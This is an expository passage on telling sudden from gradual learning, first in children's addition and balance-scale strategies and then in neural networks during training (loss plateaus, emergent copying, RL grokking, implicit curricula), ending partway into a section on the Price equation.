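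The experiment would begin with children who add by count-all and can't recognize the answers to the practice sums, because children who know that 3 + 5 is 8 could judge their own answers without feedback. The researcher would tell half of the children whether each answer was right and give the other half no feedback. On every trial, coders would look for illegitimate strategies and for children checking a new method by counting everything again.

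If illegitimate strategies became common only in the group without feedback, children would seem to rely on feedback to reject them. If both groups invented new strategies but almost never illegitimate ones, that would be good evidence that children already know what addition requires. Few discoveries in either group would leave the question unanswered, so the study would need many more than eight children.

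The same children could help settle how the shortcut sum works. In SCADS, a child keeps track of the second number while counting toward the total. Hansen and colleagues assume that the child counts until the total seems right. Under both accounts, children should make more errors when the second number is larger, so the usual accuracy figures can't distinguish them. A better test would compare sums of similar size, some with answers the child recognizes and some without. If children who have just begun using the shortcut sum stop at the correct total on both kinds, they must be keeping track of the second number. If they often count past the unfamiliar totals but stop correctly at the familiar ones, they are probably relying on recognition.

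## Telling a sudden change from a gradual one

In the SCADS* program, attention and strategy strengths shift slightly from one problem to the next, yet solution times on inversion problems drop abruptly. A child who suddenly had a good idea could show the same drop. To tell these cases apart, researchers first have to know which features of a record come from the child and which come from the way they summarized it.

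### Averages that hide a jump

Suppose eight children each use only count-all up to some trial and only the min strategy from then on. One child switches on trial 10, another on trial 20, and so on up to trial 80. The group's use of the min strategy rises to 12.5% on trial 10, 25% on trial 20, and finally 100% on trial 80, which looks like gradual learning even though each child switches all at once. On trial 45, the group average is 50% because four children have switched to the min strategy and the other four still use only count-all.

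If all eight children were halfway through a gradual change, each would be near 50%. A graph of each child's record would distinguish this from a sudden change, but the group average alone would not.

Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners. Each learner's accuracy jumped from about 50% to nearly 100%, but the jumps came at different times, so the group average rose smoothly. A theory of gradual learning could fit that average well without accurately describing any individual learner.

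Averaging over a session can also hide a jump within one child. If a child does seven sums a day and switches completely to a new strategy after the third, the child has used it on 57% of that day's sums, which looks like a halfway stage. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that both kinds of averaging have made animals' learning look slower than it is.

### Lining records up on the first use

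Backward alignment removes the problem of different switching times. The researcher renumbers each child's trials so that the discovery trial is trial 0, then averages across children. For the eight children above, the average is now correct: 0% before trial 0 and 100% from then on.

Unfortunately, the method produces much the same jump for children who never changed.

| Child | Before the first use | On the first use | Afterward |
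| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switches completely | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the strategy at random on 10% of trials throughout | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Starts at 10% and slowly increases | 0% | 100% | 10%, then rising |

The first two columns of percentages are true by definition, so the evidence has to come from the trials before the strategy first appeared and from how often the child used it later. One clue is how many trials passed before the first use. A child who has a constant 10% chance of using a strategy on each trial has a 12% chance of not using it in the first 20 trials, but only a 1.5% chance in the first 40. A long wait followed by frequent use is therefore good evidence of a real change.

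In Siegler and Jenkins's addition study, children who had discovered the min strategy used it on about 24% of their counting trials before the challenge problems. At that rate, a child would have only a 0.4% chance of going 20 counting trials without using it, so a child who went that long and then used it a quarter of the time had probably learned something. A gap of that length is much weaker evidence of learning for the children who seemed unaware of the strategy, since they rarely used it.

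Solution times have a similar problem. A child's overall average includes quick trials that used the min strategy, which can't come before the child discovers it, so the trials just before the discovery will tend to look slow by comparison.

Smith and Ell identify a related bias in studies that align learners' data at the point where they reach a standard of accuracy. They divided trials into blocks of six and looked for the start of a long run of blocks with at least five correct answers. The block just before the run must have four or fewer correct answers, because otherwise it would be part of the run. If a learner has a 90% chance of answering each trial correctly throughout, blocks with four or fewer correct answers average 64% correct, so the aligned data would show a sudden improvement even though the learner had not improved.

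ALCOVE, a computer model that learns categories by small adjustments, produced an aligned learning curve that seemed to leap. But when Smith and Ell froze the model just before the leap and tested it at length, it was already right more than 90% of the time.

People's leaps held up under a similar check. In one experiment, people sorted striped patterns that varied in the width and tilt of the stripes, and their average accuracy rose from 56% before they reached the standard to 97% afterward. In another, with rectangles, it rose from 55% to 96%. Smith and Ell simulated 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after a change, and only those close to the observed accuracies produced such figures. Learners near chance rarely get five out of six right by luck, so the selection has little effect on them.

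These experiments show that adults can learn a simple rule very suddenly. But adults who had not learned the rule were nearly guessing, whereas a child who has not discovered the min strategy can still add using other strategies.

### Smooth causes with steep effects

Even a steep curve for one child may have a gradual cause. Suppose a strategy succeeds only if ten independent components all work, each with probability *p*. Its probability of success is then *p*¹⁰.

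| Reliability of each component | Success with ten components | Success with three components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

If a task requires ten independent components and each improves by one percentage point per session, success on the whole task rises by 32 points during the 20 sessions in which each component goes from 70% to 90%. It rises by another 39 points in the next seven sessions. A researcher who tested the components separately would see the same steady improvement throughout.

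The calculation is less useful for the min strategy, which seems to need only three or four separate components. With three components, success rises much more evenly. The components may also not be independent. If a child does everything well on good days and everything badly on other days, the whole strategy succeeds about as often as each component. The account also predicts many failed attempts while the components are unreliable, unless the child avoids the strategy until the components improve.

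How children choose between strategies can have a similar effect. Under a logistic rule,

probability of choosing the new strategy = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k* × *d*)),

where *d* is the strength of the new strategy minus the strength of the old one. The number *k* sets how much a small difference in strength matters.

| Difference in strength (*d*) | Use of the new strategy if *k* = 1 | Use of the new strategy if *k* = 5 |
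| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 27% | 1% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 8% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| 1 | 73% | 99% |

Suppose *d* rises by 0.05 per session and *k* is 5. Over the ten sessions in which *d* goes from −1 to −0.5, the child's use of the new strategy rises from 1% to 8%, and the child seems hardly to change. Over the next 20 sessions, use rises to 92%, even though the strengths are still changing at the same rate.

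This steepness comes from the rule, and nobody has measured *k* in these children. In Siegler's models, too, the choice depends on a strategy's strength relative to its competitors, but that effect need not be steep. If a child chose each strategy in proportion to its share of the total strength, a strategy's use would rise as steadily as its share.

Both calculations produce a gradual change. With enough trials at each stage, a researcher would see the child's chance of using the strategy pass through 20%, 50% and 80%. But each trial shows only whether the child used the strategy, so if the whole change takes five trials, the record will look the same as a sudden jump.

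### Gradual improvement within each strategy

Psychologists long summarized the effect of practice on speed with a smooth curve called the power law of practice:

time on trial *N* = *B* × *N*^(−α),

where *B* is the time on the first trial and α controls how quickly the person speeds up. If *B* is 12 seconds and α is 0.3, the tenth trial takes 6 seconds and the hundredth takes 3. If people switch to faster strategies as they practice, though, their times should not follow one smooth curve.

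Delaney and colleagues (1998) examined this conflict using four mental arithmetic experiments that had recorded strategies on every trial. In three of them, participants repeatedly saw problems such as 45 × 27 and had 850 milliseconds to decide whether to recall the answer or calculate it. When the researchers averaged over participants, a single curve explained more than 99% of the variation in average times, so there was little reason to fit separate curves for recall and calculation.

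The result was different for individual participants. The researchers compared a single curve with separate curves for each strategy in 46 cases where a participant had used each strategy on at least 30% of trials. The separate curves, based on how often the person had practiced each strategy, predicted the times better in all 46. The single curve improved that prediction in only one case, and only slightly.

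The fourth experiment followed one man, G.G., through more than 600 sessions of mental multiplication. After session 500, he learned a new strategy for problems with a two-digit multiplier. Fitting separate curves to the old and new strategies improved the predictions for all of these problems, but not for most types of problem with a one-digit multiplier, where the new strategy didn't apply. G.G. was also slower at first with the new strategy than he had been with the old one, as children may be on their first min trial.

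The results show that people get faster at particular strategies and that a curve for the whole task can blur this, but they are weaker evidence of sudden change. Recalling an answer is much faster than calculating it, so knowing which a person did on a given trial would improve the predictions even if neither strategy ever got faster. People also switched back and forth between calculating and recalling, on average between two and just over three times per problem.

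Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found similar breaks in 25,280 records from online brain-training games, each with 500 scores. The averages were again smooth. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of participants, depending on the game. The others had records made up of several curves. Scores fell immediately at 78% of the breaks between curves, but the new curve usually overtook the old one within 50 games.

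In a test on simulated data, Donner and Hardy's method wrongly split 18% of the records that followed a single curve. False breaks therefore can't account for most of their result. But the games did not record how people played, so the researchers inferred that the breaks were changes of strategy.

### What catastrophe theory would count as a jump

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how small, smooth changes in conditions can push a system from one stable state into another. Its most common model in psychology, the cusp, has stable states that satisfy

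*a* + *bx* − *x*³ = 0.

Here *x* could be a child's tendency to use a new strategy, where negative values mean a tendency to use the old one. Then *a* is the pressure toward the new strategy, and *b* determines whether two stable states can exist at once.

Suppose *b* is 3 and *a* rises slowly from −3. The child's tendency, *x*, stays negative until *a* reaches 2, when *x* jumps from −1 to 2. If *a* then falls, *x* stays positive until *a* reaches −2, when *x* jumps from 1 to −2. When *a* is between −2 and 2, the child's behavior depends on which side *a* entered that range from. If *b* is zero or negative, *x* does not jump, and it follows the same path whether *a* rises or falls.

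Researchers can't observe *a* and *b* directly, so they look for signs called catastrophe flags. *Complex systems research in Psychology*, a book on such models, lists eight. One is a distribution of scores with two peaks and few scores in between. Another is hysteresis, in which the switch to the new behavior and the switch back happen at different points. A third is unusually high variability near the jump, because the system recovers slowly from small disturbances there.

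Some of these signs are weak evidence on their own. A steep logistic rule would also give most children scores near 0% or 100%. Variability can rise simply because a child mixes two strategies. If one strategy always takes 12 seconds and the other 2.7, the standard deviation of the child's times is 2.8 seconds when the child uses the faster one on 10% of trials and 4.7 seconds when the child uses it on half. The standard deviation falls again as the child uses the faster strategy on most trials, so it can rise and fall without a tipping point. The conference abstract *Anticipating or merely characterizing change* adds that researchers have so far used rising variance mostly to anticipate simple kinds of transition.

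Hysteresis is a better test, because under a fixed logistic rule a given difference in strength between strategies always leads to the same amount of use, whether that difference has been rising or falling.

### The balance-scale tests

In *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001), Jansen and van der Maas looked for five of the flags in a task Siegler used in the 1970s. Children see a balance beam with weights on each side and predict which side will go down. Children who use Rule I consider only the number of weights. Those who use Rule II also consider distance from the center, but only if the numbers are equal. The two rules give different answers when equal weights hang at unequal distances.

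In the first experiment, 314 children aged 6 to 10 took a paper test. Their scores had two clear peaks, at the values expected for the two rules. To look for hysteresis, Jansen and van der Maas gave children nine problems in a row in which the weights were equal and the difference in distance grew from one peg to five, then shrank again. Some children might start to take distance into account as the difference became more obvious, and the researchers wanted to see when those children would stop.

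| What the child did | Children |
| --- | --- |
| Ignored distance throughout | 100 |
| Used distance throughout | 102 |
| Started using distance and never stopped (sudden jump) | 26 |
| Stopped at a smaller difference than the one at which they started (hysteresis) | 7 |
| Started and stopped at the same difference | 11 |
| Gave some other pattern or missed a problem | 68 |

Jansen and van der Maas found four of the five flags of a sudden change: two-peaked scores, a gap between the peaks, sudden jumps and hysteresis. They did not find the fifth, divergence, which they had expected to appear as more distinct peaks on problems with more weights. A second experiment, with 302 children, used an adapted version of the test. They concluded that the four flags strongly supported a discontinuous change from Rule I to Rule II.

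Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, showed that a gradual learner can produce the same four flags. They used a small neural network that contains no rules and learns by many slight adjustments. The original version produced two-peaked scores but no hysteresis or sudden jumps, because nothing in it could change during the test. They then added random noise and let the network's answers adjust how much attention it gave to weight and distance. The new version showed hysteresis in 2.0% of 1,680 test sessions and sudden jumps in 5.2%, compared with 2.2% and 8.3% for the children.

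The flags therefore can't prove that a change was discontinuous. The book's *Epilogue* argues that combining them with statistical fitting answers the main criticisms of catastrophe models in the social sciences, but researchers would still have to show that the cusp model fits better than a gradual model such as this one.

The seven cases of hysteresis are also weak evidence, because one careless mistake can produce the same pattern. A child who notices distance only when the difference is at least three pegs might make a mistake the first time it reaches three. The record would then show the child starting at four and stopping at three, which counts as hysteresis. A mistake at three on the way down would produce the opposite pattern, starting at three and stopping at four. If the seven cases were mistakes, the opposite pattern should be about as common, but the published counts don't separate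 it from other irregular records.

Some sudden jumps occur even without changing distances. In a control test that kept the distances the same and changed only the shade of the weights, nine children still began using distance partway through and continued to do so. They may have learned from seeing similar problems repeatedly, even without feedback.

However, the network skipped the middle scores less often than the children did. Of the 54 children who scored 1 on a short test before the nine problems and higher on one afterward, 31 moved to the middle scores of 2 or 3, and 23 (43%) went straight to 4 or 5. In the network, only 11% of such improvements skipped the middle. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have changed abruptly, but stress that large jumps were rare in the whole group, though they were less rare among the children who improved. The test also had so few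 questions that one lucky answer could turn a 3 into a 4.

A researcher could run a stronger test on addition by ordering sums so that the advantage of the min strategy grows and then shrinks, from 2 + 3 up to 2 + 23 and back. A child who, on the way down, still uses the strategy on sums smaller than the one where they adopted it may be showing hysteresis or may just have learned that it works. Repeating the series several times would help tell these apart. With hysteresis, the child should return to the old strategy and show the same pattern of switching each time. A child who has learned should start the next series already using the min strategy on smaller sums.

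### Sudden in behavior, gradual in mechanism?

Siegler concludes that whether a change is sudden or gradual depends on the level of analysis. In the inversion study, the shortcut appeared suddenly in children's behavior, with solution times dropping sharply from one trial to the next. At the level of mechanism, he argues, slow changes in activation and attention produced it.

The evidence that behavior changed suddenly is good. Solution times dropped by much more than the coding rule required. Children who practiced only inversion problems also kept using the shortcut for the rest of the session in which they first reported it, so their first reports were not just occasional uses of a strategy they had always had. Most went back to calculating a week later, which shows that the change was temporary but not that it was gradual.

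The account of gradual change comes from SCADS*, a program that Siegler and Araya designed to make small adjustments. They could inspect its activations because they had built them in. A different program could have a fixed chance of discovering the shortcut on each inversion problem, with nothing building up beforehand, and it would also produce a sudden drop in solution times.

Some indirect evidence suggests a buildup in children. Most used negation before the shortcut, so they were already skipping part of the calculation. Children who practiced only inversion problems also needed fewer of them to find the shortcut than children who practiced a mixture of inversion and standard problems. If each inversion problem offered the same independent chance of discovery, both groups should have needed about the same number. Practice on one problem may have made discovery on the next more likely,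 as in SCADS*. But the standard problems could instead have lowered the chance by encouraging children to work from left to right.

Eye tracking could test the mechanism more directly. SCADS* predicts that children will look at the last two numbers sooner and sooner over the trials leading up to their first fast answer. Researchers would have to compare these trials with equally late trials from children who had not yet found the shortcut, because everyone's gaze might change with practice. A steady shift found only in the children about to discover the shortcut would support Siegler's account. If their gaze changed only on the discovery trial, gradual changes in attention would be a poor explanation of the discovery.

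A hidden change can be faster than a visible one. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and not after another. The mice improved slowly on ordinary trials, but on occasional trials with no water available, they distinguished the tones much earlier. This suggests that they had learned the difference quickly but took longer to act on it consistently. Children may similarly discover the min strategy on a single trial but take weeks to use it regularly.

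## Looking for gradual preparation when a model changes strategy in training

A neural network can also go from failing at a task to doing it almost perfectly within a short stretch of training. The network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. In ordinary training, a program compares the network's outputs with the correct ones, calculates an error score called the loss, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Each change is one step, and a run may have many thousands. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one step, and a loss plateau is a long stretch in which the loss hardly falls. In reinforcement learning, which Hansen and colleagues used for their addition program, the changes instead make better-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

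### From trials to checkpoints

To find out whether anything was improving before a jump in performance, a researcher needs closely spaced checkpoints around it, but can't know in advance when it will come. One solution is to save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, find the two on either side of the jump, and rerun training from the earlier one to the later one, saving every 10 steps. The rerun has to use the same training examples in the same order and restore the training program's settings, or the jump may come at a different step.

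At each checkpoint, the researcher should classify the strategy used on every problem, as in a study of children, rather than only check the result. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows a program that learns to move through a grid to a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner about a third of the time. At first the program moves up and left with equal probability. Later it heads for the top-left region and passes through the cheese on the way if it can. Finally it goes straight to the cheese. All three strategies succeed when the cheese is in the corner, so only the other positions show which one the program is using. Similarly, 2 + 5 shows whether a child counts on from the first number or from the larger one, but 5 + 2 does not.

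Overall percentages can also hide a change in how a network chooses strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a network to use different strategies from its earlier training data on different problems. Suppose a network at first chooses between two strategies at random, using each on half of its problems, and later uses each only on the half it suits. Each strategy's overall share stays at 50%, although the network now chooses much better.

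The researcher also has to measure components separately. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the main tools. A probe is a small separate program trained to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of the network into another to see if the output changes. Ablation removes or corrupts part of the activity to see if performance breaks down. These tools help establish three different findings that are easy to confuse.

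| Finding | Evidence for it | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The component was present early | A probe or separate test detects it well before the jump | Whether the network uses it |
| The component improved steadily | Repeated measurements rise up to the jump | Whether it helped to cause the jump |
| The component was necessary | Networks that can't acquire it never make the jump | Whether it was enough without other components |

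Ablating a component of a trained network shows only whether the trained network relies on it. The component could matter during learning and be useless afterward, or the network could have learned the strategy another way without it. To test whether the component is necessary for learning the strategy, the researcher has to block it during training.

The result of one run could be due to chance, so the researcher should repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and often the order of the examples. If the component improved before the strategy appeared in all ten runs, chance would be a poor explanation, because that would happen only about once in 1,000 sets of ten if either were equally likely to come first.

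The researcher should also track the old strategy after the jump. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes how strategies compete during reinforcement learning and concludes that training can push a network away from a strategy that is correct but less general. To see this happen, the researcher should sample many attempts at each problem, because a strategy that the network uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in sixteen attempts.

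Many evaluations instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text. If the new strategy has a 60% chance at the point where the two strategies diverge, greedy decoding will produce it every time, and the old one will seem to have disappeared.

### How a slow rise comes to look vertical

Suppose a network's use of a new strategy rises at a constant rate from 0% at step 20,200 to 100% at step 20,800.

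| Step | Actual use | Seen with greedy decoding | Seen with sampling every 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20,300 | 17% | 0% | No checkpoint |
| 20,400 | 33% | 0% | No checkpoint |
| 20,600 | 67% | 100% | No checkpoint |
| 20,700 | 83% | 100% | No checkpoint |
| 21,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sparse record has one checkpoint at 0% and the next at 100%, and it would look the same if the change had taken a single step. Saving more checkpoints solves this problem but not the one in the third column, because greedy decoding switches from 0% to 100% at step 20,500 no matter how many checkpoints are saved.

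*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the main studies of sudden changes in language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. It used the Pythia models, whose public checkpoints (copies saved during training) double in spacing up to step 512, then come every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The probability of the correct answer stayed very small and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. Pythia models process about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) per step, so those two checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens of training apart.

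Kendiukhov describes Olsson and colleagues' analysis of 34 models, in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict what came next. This happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which corresponds to steps 1,250 to 2,500 for Pythia. If Pythia models changed at the same point, only the checkpoint at step 2,000 would fall within the transition.

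### What changes during a loss plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) recorded a much smaller network at far closer intervals. The network reads 16 numbers, each between 1 and 16, then copies the first one and gives the sum of each neighboring pair, subtracting 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For a sequence that begins 5, 9, 14, 2, the correct answer begins 5, 14, 6, 16. Each training step uses 256 new sequences, so the network can't improve by memorizing old ones.

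The network is a transformer, the type used in most language models. A transformer uses a process called attention to set how much information each position takes from earlier ones. To add 9 and 14, for example, the network should attend to those two numbers. Gopalani and Hu measured

attention progress = attention to the useful positions / total attention.

A network that spread its attention evenly over about 25 positions, two of them useful, would score about 0.08. During training, the score rose from near 0 to near 0.8. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was hardly falling.

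The network's answers also changed during the plateau. It soon learned to copy the first number, but filled most of the remaining places with repeated numbers. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the numbers in its output matched the number that followed. The repetition then declined while the loss was still nearly flat, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change. The same network design also learned part of the answer first when adding numbers of up to four digits. During the plateau, it got only the leading digit of the total right, which is always 0 or 1 because the format leaves room for a fifth digit.

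So attention did improve before the loss dropped. To test whether this affected the timing of the drop, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the useful positions by a constant during training. Multiplying it by 10 made the loss drop sooner, whether they began at the first step or at step 25, 50 or 75. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 from the start greatly delayed the drop.

They also copied the attention settings from a trained network into a new one, then trained only the remaining parts. The new network learned much faster and had no significant plateau. A head start on the other main parts of the network did not remove the plateau, so the benefit came from attention. This is strong evidence that slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau.

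It is weaker evidence that the network needed this attention pattern. Networks with reduced attention to the useful positions still learned the task eventually, and another procedure would also work. In the example, after giving 6 as the third answer, a network could find the fourth by adding the new number, 2, and subtracting the one that has dropped out, 9. This gives −1, or 16 after adding 17. A network that worked this way would get every answer right but score poorly on attention progress.

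A researcher could tell the two procedures apart by replacing the third answer with a wrong number. The error would carry over to the fourth answer only if the network calculated that answer from the third. The high final score suggests that the networks in this study mostly added the two numbers directly.

Gopalani and Hu found similar repetition early in the training of real language models. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, the internal representations of different output positions were nearly parallel at step 150 (a similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction). By step 600, the similarity had fallen to 0.43. The early repetitive phase therefore also occurs in larger networks, but this result doesn't link it to a later jump in any particular ability.

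### Do random starting times rule out steady preparation?

Baherwani and colleagues examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, the model was given a string of characters, then the same string without its last character, and had to supply the missing character. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this by the end of training, but some of the smaller models never did. The training step at which the ability appeared varied widely between runs of the same size, although larger models acquired it earlier on average.

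The researchers compared the first checkpoint that could solve the problem with the one before it. A transformer divides its attention among many units called heads. For each head, they recorded where it attended in the later checkpoint and made the same head in the earlier checkpoint attend to the same places. Making this change in the 16 most helpful heads at once raised the earlier checkpoint's probability of the correct answer to about the later checkpoint's level. Copying required at least two kinds of head, one that attended to the previous token and one that found the text to copy.

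This is good evidence that the rest of the network was ready before it could solve the problem. But the earlier checkpoint was at most 1,000 steps before the later one, so the experiment doesn't show how long the rest had been ready. Patching the same attention into checkpoints 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps earlier would help show when it became ready. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which could exaggerate how well patching works. It would be fairer to choose the heads on one prompt and patch them on another.

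Different prompts for the same copying task shared some of their important heads. In the 410-million-weight models, the average overlap was 23%, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random. But the model began to solve different prompts at different training steps, so an average over many prompts could hide the jumps, just as an average over a group of children can hide jumps in each child's performance.

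Random starting times could mean that the networks made no gradual progress before they changed strategy. If a network had the same small chance of finding the right attention pattern at every step, one that had trained for 50,000 steps without success would be no closer to finding it than one that had just started. The standard deviation of the waiting times would then be about equal to their average. But the times would also vary if every network improved steadily at its own speed. If a network had to find four equally difficult parts by chance, one after another, the standard deviation would be half the average.

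Ten runs per size give only a rough estimate of the spread, and runs that never succeed make the spread harder to interpret. Measuring attention at the same early step in every run would be more informative. If the runs with the most progress at that step were also the first to jump, the change was building up before the jump. If early progress didn't predict the order in which runs jumped, and attention changed only at the jump, there would be little reason to believe in steady preparation.

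Baherwani and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind from a simpler task. A network receives 16 random bits. Each output bit depends on three of them and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. The network has to learn which three bits matter for each output. During training, the loss dropped suddenly on one output after another, in an order that varied with the random seed.

During one of these drops, two heads spread their attention almost evenly at step 2,500 but focused on the right bits by step 3,000. Their entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, fell at the same time as the loss. Attention therefore seemed to change as suddenly as performance, unlike in the study by Gopalani and Hu.

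But entropy is not very sensitive to early progress. If attention to each of the three right bits rose from 6.25% to 10%, their combined share would grow from 19% to 30%, while entropy would fall by only about 1%. Attention progress, which measures that share directly, would be a better way to look for a slow start.

In both studies, directing attention to the right places removed or greatly shortened the plateau. On a harder version of the bit task, in which each output depends on eight of the 16 bits, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with help it learned in under 1,000. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16 but only 560 ways to choose three, so the task may be harder because there are more possibilities to search. Random starting times are therefore compatible with steady preparation, but only the moving-sum study clearly shows attention improving before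 the loss drops.

### Hundreds of steps near zero, then success

If reinforcement learning rewards only complete success, a network that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way around this problem for a language model with 4 billion weights. They gave it puzzles in a programming language they had invented. In one family of puzzles, the model had to write a program that accepted a colored tape only if the tape contained a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

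Before training, the model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If this result covers the 100 test puzzles, the model had no successes in 12,800 attempts. Its average success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,300, so the test can't show that the right strategy was absent.

Sun and colleagues used a common training method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO can't learn from a problem if every attempt fails, and the model did not improve when it was rewarded only for complete success. They therefore began by rewarding the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. This helped at first but stopped working after about 100 steps, when the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program.

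Sun and colleagues then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed them all. The success rate then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term originally used for a network that memorizes its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones.

A model can learn a lot while its success rate still looks close to zero on a graph. The model made 768 attempts per step. At a success rate of 0.01%, it would write a correct program about once every 13 steps, and at 0.5%, about four times per step. This fifty-fold improvement would be almost invisible on a graph from 0% to 100%, so the researcher should also plot the success rate on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space.

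The rise may not need a hidden component at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an equation for how a strategy's probability, *p*, grows under simplified conditions. Without the penalty that training often applies for moving too far from the original model,

growth in *p* per unit of training = *k* × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²,

where *k* is a constant. The strategy grows very slowly while it is rare, because the model seldom uses it and so seldom gets a reward for it. The following table gives the training time for each part of the rise if *k* is 1.

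| Change in the strategy's probability | Training time |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 units |
| 1% to 10% | 95 units |
| 10% to 90% | 27 units |

The strategy's probability stays below 1% for 88% of this time, then the strategy takes over quickly, although the strategy itself has not improved. If this explains the plateau, starting at 0.2% instead of 0.1% should roughly halve the total time. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable method for testing this. The method is to train versions of a model to make a chosen behavior more or less likely, then compare how they respond to the same reinforcement learning.

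Sun and colleagues also tested whether practice on related puzzles could replace the warm-up reward. After training on basic puzzles, the model practiced one of two other families of puzzles, about equal in difficulty, before training on the target puzzles. In one family, it had to recognize patterns in the colors. In the other, it had to treat the colors as digits and compare numbers. The model mastered the target puzzles almost completely after practicing with patterns, but had little success after practicing with numbers.

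This suggests that learning to recognize patterns helped the model more than general practice with the programming language. But the two families could differ in other ways, and repeating the comparison with several seeds and other puzzles would make the result more convincing. Pattern practice was also not necessary, since the model had already mastered the target puzzles after the warm-up reward alone.

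Steady improvement on a partial measure doesn't always lead to a jump. On another, harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then leveled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. A researcher who had seen only the early rise might have wrongly predicted a discovery.

### Easier problems that prepare for harder ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that practice on easy problems can prepare a network for hard ones while its success on the hard ones stays near zero. The network starts from a given state and has to follow a list of *L* instructions in the right order. It can already carry out any single instruction, and the researchers keep this skill fixed. It has to learn, through attention, which instruction comes next. It is rewarded only if the final state is right.

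Apart from lucky guesses, the reward and the strength of the learning signal approximately follow

reward = Δ^*L*

learning signal ∝ Δ^*L* × (1 − Δ),

where Δ measures how reliably the network gets one step right. The reward behaves like the joint success of several components, which can also rise steeply from a gradual cause. The second formula explains how a mixture of easy and hard problems can sustain that cause. A problem teaches the network most when the network sometimes succeeds at it but can still improve.

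The following invented example uses the standard attention formula. It assumes that the chance of getting a step right equals the share of attention on the correct instruction.

| Weight on the right instruction relative to each wrong one | Success on 5-step problems | Success on 35-step problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 19% | Almost 0% |
| 100 times | 82% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 31% |
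| 10,000 times | 99.8% | 89% |

As the weight rises from 10 to 100 times, the network gets closer to solving the long problems, but its success on them hardly changes. The short problems drive this progress, but they help less as the network masters them, because it has less left to improve on them.

If each level of difficulty is many times longer than the last, the theorem predicts a long plateau between 99% success on one level and 1% on the next. Success on the harder level should then rise to 99% much more quickly. If the levels are closer together, the harder problems begin to contribute before the easier ones stop, and the plateau is much shorter.

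Huang and colleagues tested this with a small network. When they trained it on problems with 5, 15 and 45 steps, it progressed fairly smoothly from each length to the next. When they trained it on only 5-step and 35-step problems, its success rate on the longer ones stayed near zero until training ended. This supports the prediction of a long plateau, but the sudden rise predicted to follow it did not occur.

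They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to multiply numbers. When they trained it only on five-digit numbers, it got none right in 1,000 steps. When they trained it on a mixture of three to nine digits, it began to improve at each length soon after the one before. With only three, six and nine digits, it improved at the next length only after a long delay, and it never solved the nine-digit problems.

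The researchers tested 200 problems of each length every 25 steps, so a model that scored zero could still have had a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. The multiplication results also show only how accuracy changed, so they don't confirm that attention inside the language model was improving as the theorem describes.

In the theory, the researchers build in the one-step skill from the start, while attention improves during training. Whether the network needs to practice shorter problems first depends on its feedback. If it gets a reward only for the final answer, long problems alone initially provide such a weak learning signal that training hardly progresses. If it receives the correct answer at every step, it can learn long problems without that practice.

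### When a component spreads without helping

A component can become more common as a strategy spreads even if it contributes nothing to it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be a strategy or any other recognizable feature of a model's attempts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, approach the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average traits of a population.

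In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait and the reward / average reward.

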